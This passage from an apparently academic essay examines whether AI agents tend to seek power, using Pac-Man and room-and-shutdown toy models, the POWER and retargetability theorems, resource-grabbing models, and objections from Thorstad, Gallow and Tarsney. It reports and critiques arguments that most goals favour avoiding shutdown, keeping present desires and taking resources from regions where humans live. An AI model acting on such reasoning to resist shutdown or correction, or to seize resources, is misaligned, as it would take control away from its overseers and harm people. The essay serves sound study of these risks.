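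Some of what the network had learned was still useful for the opposite aim. Soemers and colleagues trained the 11×11 network for another twenty hours on misère Hex, after which it beat the specialist in 98 per cent of games. The specialist had only had twenty hours of training in total, so part of the advantage may have come from extra training. In another run, the researchers first reset the final layers, which turn the network's internal description of the board into moves and evaluations. After the extra training, the network still won 93 per cent of games. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021), a paper from the same research group, concludes that, for this pair of games, policies and evaluations do not transfer well, but learned features of the board can help.

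This fits what we would expect from two players with opposite aims. Both need to know which stones are connected, but one wants the connection and the other must avoid it. But the benefit was not reliable, as a network from the 19×19 board won only 3 per cent of its misère games after the same extra training.

### Hundreds of games

In general game playing, one program has to play many games, including some its programmers didn't have in mind, so it needs *heuristics* (simple rules for judging a position) that work across games. Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021), in *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, tested such rules on 695 board games. Their programs looked only two moves ahead and then judged the position by a single heuristic, such as having more pieces or more legal moves. They also tested the opposite of each heuristic.

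Across a large collection of games, programs did better on average when they preferred having more pieces or more legal moves. Those that preferred more pieces won an average of 62.1 per cent of their games, and those that preferred more legal moves won 57.8 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for a program with no preference. Programs that preferred fewer pieces won 39.9 per cent, and those that preferred fewer legal moves won 43.6 per cent.

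However, preferring fewer pieces was the best of all the heuristics in 12 games, and preferring fewer moves was the best in 13, each about 2 per cent of the collection. Preferring more moves was the best heuristic in only 65 games, so a habit can help on average without often being the best choice. Yudkowsky's definition is about where the best policy lies, so an average above 50 per cent is not enough to meet it.

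The researchers then tried to predict the best heuristic from a description of the game's rules. Choosing the predicted heuristic for each game would give an average win rate of 71 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for always preferring more pieces. Knowing the game therefore helped considerably. But the games differed in both their moves and their aims, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

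The study provides limited evidence about convergence for two reasons. People invented these games because they are interesting to play, and many involve capturing pieces, so they are not a fair sample of possible goals. The programs were also weak. A player that looks only two moves ahead needs a rule of thumb because it can't see how the game will end, whereas a stronger player could work out when to ignore the rule.

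Programmers sometimes make such a rule part of the goal. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) describes a reward based on mobility. If the first player wins, the reward is the average number of moves available to that player per turn, divided by the opponent's average. If the first player loses, the reward is minus the opponent's average divided by the first player's. If the first player averages 30 available moves and the opponent averages 20, a win scores 1.5 and a loss scores −0.67.

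Suppose the player can choose between a certain win with equal mobility, worth 1, and a plan that gives these averages of 30 and 20 but wins only 80 per cent of the time. The plan's expected reward is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.67, or about 1.07, so the player should prefer it. A player who only wanted to win would take the certain win. Both players might keep plenty of moves available in most games, and we could tell them apart only when extra mobility reduced the chance of winning.

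### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is a more general measure of an agent's options that doesn't depend on any goal. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can convey to its own later observations:

empowerment in state s = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A

A is the agent's next action or series of actions, and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I(A; S′) is the number of bits someone could learn about the actions from the observation. If nothing is random, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Actions that lead to the same observation count only once, and actions whose effects the agent cannot observe add nothing.

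An agent in a corridor of five squares can move left, move right or stay, and can see which square it is on. From the middle square it can reach any of the five in two moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From an end square it can reach only three, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If square 5 is a trap that the agent can enter but never leave, its empowerment there is zero bits, because it has only one possible future.

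| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits without the trap | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Bits with a trap on square 5 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 0 |

An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment goes to square 3 and stays there, so it avoids the trap without having a goal about traps. In a simulation by Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone (2011), an agent that maximised empowerment, with no reward for balancing, swung a hanging pendulum upright and kept it balanced because it could do more with the pendulum in that position.

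The middle of the corridor is also a good place to wait for instructions. If the agent will be sent to one of the five squares, each equally likely, the trip takes an average of 1.2 moves from square 3 and 2 moves from square 1. Once the agent knows where to go, waiting in the middle has no further use, and if its goal is to press a button on square 5, it should walk into the trap.

For an agent that maximises empowerment, having options is a final goal, so it will keep them even when they are no longer useful. Empowerment doesn't measure how good the options are. In the pawn ending above, White's five losing moves lead to five different positions, so White's empowerment over one move is again 2.32 bits. Under the International rules of antichess, a player who has lost every piece wins with zero bits of empowerment. An agent that maximised empowerment might follow Bodlaender and Fourrière's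 advice for most of the game but would then try to avoid winning.

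## What do the theorems about "most goals" prove?

Experiments with games can test a behaviour against only a few goals, but a theorem can cover every goal that a mathematical model allows, if the model is simple enough to reason about. Most of the theorems on convergence count how many goals favour one choice over another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved an earlier set of theorems based on resources instead.

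### States, actions and rewards

The counting theorems began with a standard model called a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. At each time step, the agent receives the reward that its reward function assigns to the current state.

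A simple example is a very small Pac-Man maze in which the player starts at a fork. Going left means running into a ghost, which ends the game. Going right leads to a corridor, where the player can choose between an apple and a cherry. The ghost, the apple and the cherry are *terminal states*, which the player can never leave, so it collects the same reward there forever.

The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γ^t. Suppose the fork and the corridor give nothing, the ghost gives 5 and the apple gives 10. The totals are:

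left, to the ghost: 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5γ/(1 − γ)

right, to the apple: 10γ² + 10γ³ + … = 10γ²/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 45 and going right is worth 81, so the best policy is to go right. With γ = 0.4, going left is worth 3.33 and going right is worth 2.67, so the impatient agent runs into the ghost because the reward there starts one step sooner. Short delays matter less as γ gets closer to 1. A discount rate of exactly 1 is shorthand for maximising average reward over the long run.

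### Six arrangements in Pac-Man

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the three endings. It assigns the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the endings in every possible way. The agent's reward depends only on which ending it reaches.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best ending | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Left |
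| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry | Right |

Two arrangements favour death, because the ghost has the highest reward, and four favour survival. In either of the first two, swapping the ghost's reward with the apple's makes the apple best, and swapping it with the cherry's makes the cherry best. Applying both swaps to each of the two gives four different arrangements that favour survival.

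An *orbit* is the set of all rearrangements of the same rewards. Any three different numbers give the same four-to-two result. If two endings tie for the highest reward, as with 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has only three members. In one, both fruits have a higher reward than the ghost. In the other two, the ghost ties with a fruit for the highest reward, so death is never the only best ending.

The argument works within each orbit separately, so it needs no assumption about which numbers are likely. Yudkowsky's count of programs, by contrast, depends on the programming language. But the argument does assume that the agent is patient, meaning that γ is high. If γ is 0.4 and the corridor always gives nothing, the agent also runs into the ghost when the ghost is worth 5, so dying is optimal in four of the six arrangements.

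### A measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already used this kind of counting for a much wider range of worlds. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s. V*(s) is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the best policy for R. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a stated probability distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot influence.

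The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. If the agent collected the same reward r at every later step, the total would be rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. Without the fraction, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

For example, if each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, because it has only one future. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Each extra option adds less than the one before, and with nine options the POWER is 9/10.

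Empowerment, the measure of options that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced, can rank states differently from POWER. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their small worlds, empowerment keeps changing as that number grows, depending on whether the number is odd or even. Two states can also have the same empowerment even though only one of them lets the agent choose an early reward and a late reward independently. That state has the higher POWER. Neither measure depends on the agent's actual goal, so a state can have high POWER and still be useless to a particular agent.

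POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best policy. Under this assumption, a person buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant for agents with limited ability, which replaces the best policy with the one the agent would find.

The result also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If we were certain that the agent valued only being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by counting over orbits, as in the Pac-Man example.

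### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In their main example, an agent starts in a hall with three exits, which lead to a left room, a right room, and a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Each room has an entrance, an upper spot and a lower spot, and the agent cannot go back to the hall. From a room's entrance, it can move to either spot in that room. In the right room, it can stay in either spot for good or move between the two. In the left room, it can stay only in the lower spot, because it must leave the upper one immediately.

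We can pair each place in the left room with the matching place in the right room. In the right room, the agent can do everything it can do in the left room, and it can also stay in the upper spot. Turner and colleagues say that the options on the right *contain a copy* of the options on the left. Formally, an option is a list of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. One set of options contains a copy of another if we can turn every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one by swapping the names of paired states.

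If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the paired places reverses the agent's preference. After the swap, a plan on the right earns as much as the best plan on the left did before. The left room now offers only rewards that the right room offered before, and those were lower. Every reward function that favours going left therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favours going right, so those favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right.

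Turner and colleagues prove two general results in this way, both for every discount rate:

- If the options in one state contain a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions.
- If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. The agent must have no other way of reaching the places that the two actions lead to.

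"Most" here means only that, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller one, so a tie is allowed. Suppose one of the eight states in the example gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. If the rewarded state is in one of the two rooms, the agent should go to that room. Each room has three states, so three placements of the reward favour going left and three favour going right.

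The extra option on the right matters in other orbits. Suppose the upper spot on the left gives 10, the upper spot on the right gives 6, and every other state gives nothing. A patient agent that went left could collect 10 only every other step, averaging 5, so it should go right and collect 6 at every step. If we swap the two rewards, it should still go right, where it now collects 10 at every step.

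### Avoiding shutdown

Shutdown needs a separate result, which Turner and colleagues prove for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For any given resting place, such an agent does at least as well by ending up somewhere else under most reward functions. This applies to the lower spot in the left room as much as to the shutdown state. A robot whose best policy keeps it out of the centre of a room in the long run may still pass through the centre. But it can never leave the shutdown state, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter it.

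In the full game of Pac-Man, a player who escapes a nearby ghost can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour escaping, even though most reward functions are nothing like the game's real score.

Thorstad's summary of the example goes further than the proof. Thorstad writes that going left is better than shutdown for most reward functions at any discount rate, but this is false for the usual rates between 0 and 1. A counterexample is the set of eight reward functions that each give one state a reward of 0 and the other seven a reward of 1. Shutdown is better for two of them, those with the zero at the left entrance or in the lower left spot, because the agent has to visit both places if it goes left. Going left is better only for the one with the zero on the shutdown state. The two options are equally good for the other five.

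The difference matters because an agent can enter shutdown immediately but must go through an entrance before settling in a room. The room's options therefore don't contain an exact copy of the shutdown option. At a discount rate of 1, the entrance no longer matters, and the count in this orbit becomes one to one.

An action that leads to more POWER also isn't always the best choice for most goals. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, a short route leads to two endings, and a longer route leads to those two and a third. With independent random rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the longer route leads to a state with POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the short route. But two times in three, the best ending is one that the agent can reach sooner by the short route, so the longer route is usually a detour.

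### Retargetable decision procedures

Real agents rarely follow the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, here the ghost, and B the larger set, the apple and the cherry. A setting favours B if it makes the procedure more likely to choose an outcome in B than one in A.

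A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if one fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For an agent that picks the best ending, swapping the rewards of the ghost and the apple does this. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* if, in each orbit, n rearrangements each turn every setting that favours A into an allowed setting that favours B, and no two rearrangements ever produce the same setting. In Pac-Man, n is 2 because swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry also works.

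Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. The proof is a count:

1. Choose an orbit and collect all the settings in it that favour A. Suppose there are k of them.
2. Apply one of the rearrangements to each of these settings. This gives k settings that favour B, all different, because anyone could undo the rearrangement and recover the setting they started from.
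3. Do the same with the other rearrangements. This gives n groups of k settings, and the groups do not overlap.
4. The orbit therefore contains at least n × k settings that favour B, compared with k that favour A.

In Pac-Man, k and n are both 2, which gives the four arrangements that favour survival. In general, at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in each orbit favour B or neither side. Guaranteeing 90 per cent, the threshold Yudkowsky suggested for his count of programs, would require nine-fold retargetability (n = 9).

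The condition holds for many procedures that choose by expected utility, including some that choose badly. The table shows the six Pac-Man arrangements counted again for several procedures.

| How the agent picks an ending | Favour survival | Favour neither | Favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The lowest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random, with higher rewards much more likely | 4 | 0 | 2 |
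| At random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last row is Turner and Tadepalli's counterexample. The procedure picks the ghost whatever its setting, so no rearrangement can make it pick a fruit. This means it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though there are two fruits and only one ghost.

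The table also shows that the majority for survival doesn't have to come from good planning. An agent that picks the worst ending survives in as many arrangements as one that picks the best. An agent that picks an ending at random usually survives because there are two fruits. Even this agent needs some skill to reach the ending it picked. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

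For an agent that wants the best ending, surviving is a means to reaching the fruit. But the theorem also covers agents that survive for no such reason, so it cannot show that survival is instrumental for any particular agent.

### Actions or outcomes

For the same choice, the count of goals that favour each option can reverse depending on whether rewards apply to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. In their version, the player has five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump.

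Suppose the setting gives a reward to each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest reward. This procedure is four-fold retargetable away from "down", because the reward for "down" can be swapped with the reward for any of the other four actions. At least four-fifths of the settings in each orbit therefore favour another action or have a tie. Now suppose that the agent will die unless it goes down the ladder. If the rewards apply to the states it can reach later instead of to actions, most reward functions favour going down, because the agent can reach many more states by staying alive.

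Turner and Tadepalli also consider the screen after 1,000 steps. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room, because each new room, item and score creates new combinations. If the reward depends only on the last screen and the agent picks the screen with the highest reward, it leaves the room under most reward functions. The number n is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. This argument assumes that the agent can find its way out, which many learning programs cannot do.

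Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice. People who want a robot to clean a room usually care about the state of the room, not about which motor moves first.

### What "most" means

The theorems are about most members of each orbit, not most agents that people will build. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the theorems describe tendencies across possible goals and do not establish what any particular agent will do. For example, an agent with the first arrangement in the Pac-Man table runs into the ghost, regardless of the other five arrangements.

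Counting also gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others to become an agent's reward function, because designers try to choose good ones. They suspect that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking, but the theorems do not prove this.

The results also require more outcomes on one side than on the other, and the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes. If we treated the apple and the cherry as a single "fruit" ending, each side would have one ending. Thorstad reverses the majority by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that he calls Dreamland.

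Sometimes neither set of options contains a copy of the other, as with going left and shutting down at discount rates between 0 and 1. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds a similar difficulty in a more abstract model of decisions. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may not help much with prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

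Turner and colleagues' results apply to best policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Slight differences in randomness between two regions can also prevent an exact match between them, even if they are nearly the same in practice. Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem does not require the best policy, but they do not see how to apply it to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

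None of these theorems proves that an agent will gather resources at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, for agents with discount rates close to 1, and they say they do not yet understand when POWER-seeking agents would disempower other agents. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. That prediction depends on further assumptions about what such an AI could do and whether humans would be in its way.

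### Benson-Tilsen and Soares on resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already built a formal model that included resources in 2015, without counting goals. Their model divides the universe into regions, one of which might contain humans. The agent acts in every region at each step, and the resources it holds determine which actions are available. It values the final state of each region separately and adds up the values. It is *indifferent* to a region if every final state of that region has the same value.

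Their theorems depend on a *cheap lunch*, their term for a series of actions in one region that produces new resources without a lasting loss of existing ones. A cheap lunch may require some resources at the start, as building solar panels uses energy that the panels later replace. A cheap lunch that requires no resources at the start is a *free lunch*.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch. If some best plan leaves enough resources unused to carry out the cheap lunch, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. This result is weak because a plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also show that every best plan takes resources from the region if the new resources also make possible a plan for the other regions that is better than anything the agent could do there without extra resources.

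An agent that cares about the region may still take its resources. Suppose the agent's best and worst final states for the region differ in value by 5. If the resources would add more than 5 to the value of the rest of the universe, every best plan takes them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, which can be 0, 1 or permanently burnt. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it starts with no energy, cares about a region with three 0s, and is indifferent to another region with three bits. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one of its own 0s to change another, and can make only a single 1. If it burns all three bits in the second region, it can change all three 0s to 1s.

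If the agent also gives some value to 1s in the second region, it still interferes with that region. It may change some bits to 1 and burn others, and its best plan leaves at most one 0 there. People living in the region might have wanted a different pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer Tipler's argument from abundant resources. A larger supply elsewhere isn't enough to protect the human region, because the agent could take both unless stripping the human region uses more resources than it yields.

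Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems apply to a particular agent, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to a majority of rearranged goals. If the agent meets the conditions, all of its best plans take the resources. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not count how many goals meet the conditions. Their main condition is close to Yudkowsky's one-more-joule condition, since it assumes that the agent could use more resources to do better somewhere else. An agent that can fully achieve its goal with what it has does not meet this condition.

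The model also cannot represent Gallow's milk-carrier, because its agent values only the final state of the universe and so loses nothing by delay. It is awkward for studying self-preservation too, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent death only by adding a rule that removes the agent's useful actions when certain regions enter certain states.

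## Does counting possible goals tell us how real agents will act?

The theorems about "most goals" give the share of rearranged goals that favour an action. To predict what an agent will do, we also need to know how likely it is to have each goal:

chance that the agent does X = sum over all goals of (chance that it has the goal) × (chance that it does X if it has the goal)

In the Pac-Man maze with one ghost and two fruits, four of the six reward arrangements favour survival. If all six are equally likely, the player survives two times in three. Suppose instead that a designer tries to give the player the goal of taking the apple and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and that the player otherwise gets one of the six arrangements at random. The player then survives with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 4/6, or about 98 per cent. If the designer instead tries to give it the goal of running into the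 ghost, with the same success rate, it survives with probability 0.05 × 4/6, or about 3 per cent.

The count is four out of six for both designers. It affects the forecast only if the design fails and the failure is equally likely to produce any of the arrangements.

### Splitting one outcome into several

Even if we give every arrangement the same weight, the share depends on how finely we describe the endings. Suppose the corridor contains two cherries, one with its stem pointing left and the other right. We can count them as one ending or two. If all the rewards are different, the ghost is best in half of the arrangements when there are two endings, a third when there are three, and so on.

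| Endings in the model | Share of arrangements that favour survival |
|---|---|
| Ghost, fruit | 1/2 |
| Ghost, apple, cherry | 2/3 |
| Ghost, apple, left-stemmed cherry, right-stemmed cherry | 3/4 |
| Ghost and 99 kinds of fruit | 99/100 |

The maze is the same in every row, and noticing the stems gives no reason to expect a player to avoid ghosts more. The share rises because the count includes players that value one cherry highly and are indifferent to the other. If the two cherries always have the same reward, the share falls back to 2/3. A useful weighting therefore has to reflect which outcomes agents tend to value alike, and an orbit doesn't contain that information.

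### Dreamland

Thorstad makes a related objection to the main example of Turner and colleagues, in which an agent in a hall can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

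If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a copy of either room's options, and the theorem then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. Three states would be enough if the agent can also stay in each of them, because they can match the right room's entrance and two spots. More states make the majority larger. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1, the rest give nothing, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. With a single shutdown state, one placement of the reward favours shutdown and four favour a room. With 100 states in Dreamland, 100 placements favour Dreamland and still four favour a room.

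Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two answers, both unattractive. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers can easily fix the danger by providing a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but he points out that it gives up the counting argument, since we can no longer predict whether an agent will go through a door by counting the states behind it. We can then infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

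The second answer seems right, and it weakens the defenders' case less than Thorstad suggests. If all the states in Dreamland always have the same reward, they count as one outcome, and the original majority for the rooms returns. A paperclip maker would value all these states equally, because none contains more paperclips than any other, while states of the outside world can differ enormously. But a defender who argues this way assumes that goals mostly concern the outside world. This is plausible for machines that people build to get things done, but it isn't part of the theorem.

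### The goals an agent could have had

Thorstad also argues that facts about rearranged goals reveal little about how any particular agent will act. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two spots in the left room at 2, the two spots in the right room at 1, and everywhere else at 0. If it is patient, it will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would send it to the right room, but the agent acts on the values it actually has.

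The swaps would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad considers the suggestion that a slightly different design or training environment would have given it one, but he doubts this. He compares the agent with himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different parents, genes and upbringing, he might in principle have had the reverse values, but he does not think this could easily have happened. He then adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping was best in one of the two original arrangements and is now best in only 6 of 24, but adding crimes to the list hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

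This is a good argument against giving every arrangement the same weight. It applies equally to Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem, which also counts rearrangements.

It doesn't show what the right weights are for a machine. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent could learn enough about morality, even from imperfect training, to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent might reach that conclusion and not care. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who predicts disaster must argue that the motivation will be missing. A prediction of safety likewise needs an argument that the agent will have that motivation.

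His evidence is mostly about what models understand. He asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not and gave moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise the objection, but an answer to a hypothetical question is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the means.

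### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that even if most agents would avoid shutdown, this doesn't tell us whether they would disempower humanity. In the usual argument for catastrophe, resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense, and Thorstad considers two ways their theorems might support this. The first is that an agent keeps its options open by taking resources and preventing humans from interfering. But an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and removing humans might reduce its options because it would have fewer others to interact with. The second is that agents seek POWER, the average reward they could obtain across many possible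 goals. Thorstad replies that being better able to achieve its goals is just as useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

He accepts that the argument would work if agents believed they had to disempower humanity completely to prevent shutdown. Whether they would have to depends on what the agent can do and how people behave. An agent might be safe from shutdown because it was so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. An agent whose owners were determined to replace it would have a stronger reason to act against them. The theorems do not distinguish these cases, because they represent shutdown as a state that the agent can enter or avoid and leave out the people who might try to shut it down.

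### Gallow's random desires

Gallow replaces the count with an explicit probability distribution. He gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires, and draws the numbers at random under three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each world's number is as likely to be a given distance above that average as the same distance below it.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the numbers for the others.

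The model gives real probabilities, but they predict how actual agents will act only if those agents' desires resemble a random draw. Gallow assumes that they do for the sake of argument, though he thinks it is fair to worry that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

His worlds also include the agent's own choices, so an agent that could get the same prize in two ways may prefer one way to the other. He calls such decisions *grand world* decisions, and favours them because a real agent might, for example, dislike interrupting its calculation of pi to gather resources.

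In a single choice between two acts, such an agent favours neither. With three or more acts, or with several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected score is an average over its possible results, and an average of several independent numbers varies less than a single number. An act with a certain result is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst, than an act with an uncertain result. Suppose the numbers follow the same bell curve for every world, and that one act has a certain result while two others each depend on a coin toss. The agent picks the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent.

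The bias is limited. Given three acts, the agent chooses each one at least 25 per cent of the time, however much or little its score varies. An act whose score is always close to the average is still the best when the other two both fall below average. Each does so half the time, so both do a quarter of the time.

Gallow sees no reason why gathering resources would generally leave less to chance. An agent that improves its own thinking might leave more to chance, because it cannot predict what it will choose afterwards. If the agent is new and disruptive, even staying alive might make the future less predictable than dying.

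This result also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the player can choose between a ghost, an apple and a cherry, and is certain to get what it chooses. It has a one-in-three chance of choosing each. If we split the cherry into two outcomes according to its stem, and a coin decides which one the player gets, the chance that it chooses the cherry falls to about 30 per cent. If the player decides instead, the chance that it takes a cherry rises to 50 per cent. Both changes occur because Gallow's third condition treats the two nearly identical cherries as unrelated.

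The second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between prizes a and b, and can first change its desires so that it would choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can pick whichever prize it prefers. The agent may also care whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes to compare: changing its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting a, or keeping them and getting b. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow expects the same mechanism to apply to many other decisions, though not all.

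The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, as in his game of waiting for prizes. He uses Russian roulette to show that this differs from a bias towards survival. In each round, the agent can stop and stay alive, or play and run a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it chooses again. Only one plan stops immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

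The example depends on the safe option leaving the agent with no further choices. Outside the game, an agent usually has to stay alive to make further choices, so the same bias would then favour survival. Gallow has shown that the safer option can leave an agent with fewer later choices, but not how often this happens.

He also warns that one choice may be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

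### Ranking options by power

Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper by trying to state precisely what is true in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He assumes less than Gallow about how goals are distributed. He assumes that any rearrangement of the scores a goal gives to outcomes is as likely as the original, that no range of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. The scores need not be independent, but they apply only to final outcomes, so the agent doesn't care how it reaches them.

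Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to outcomes). In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the larger set, because it can never do worse there and for some goals it does better. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money, energy or computing power might have this effect if they improved the agent's chances whatever its goal, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

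He derives the value of survival in a similar way. By not acting, a living agent could bring about whatever would have happened after its death, and it could also bring about many other outcomes that a dead agent could not.

Tarsney treats dying and living without doing anything as the same outcome if the rest of the world turns out the same. Gallow's model does not allow this, because in a grand world decision the two lead to different worlds, which the agent may value very differently. Tarsney's approach fits a paperclip maker, which has no interest in its own existence except as a means, while Gallow's fits an agent that might have feelings about dying or about how it reaches its goal. Tarsney recognises that an agent could intrinsically dislike seeking power, and says that no goal could then be certain to converge. But if we know nothing about the agent, a dislike of power is no more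 likely than a liking for it, so he thinks a tendency towards power might remain.

His simplest ranking is less vulnerable to Dreamland than a count. If one position offers everything another does and more, describing the outcomes more finely may remove the ranking but cannot reverse it. An agent that can enter Dreamland whenever it likes has at least as much power outside as inside, however many states Dreamland has. But in Thorstad's version, an agent that enters a room gives up Dreamland for good. Neither choice offers everything the other does, so this ranking doesn't apply.

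Most real choices are like that, because each one closes off something. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents about whose goals we assume so little. His proof works with any number of outcomes from three upwards, and it is easy to follow with four:

- In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
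- In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

One agent is easy to please and scores three of the four outcomes 1 and the fourth 0. Another is hard to please and scores one outcome 1 and the other three 0. The last column of the table adds a position close to absolute power, in which the agent can make any one outcome 95 per cent likely, with the remaining 5 per cent split equally among the other three outcomes.

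| Best expected score | Position A | Position B | Near-absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

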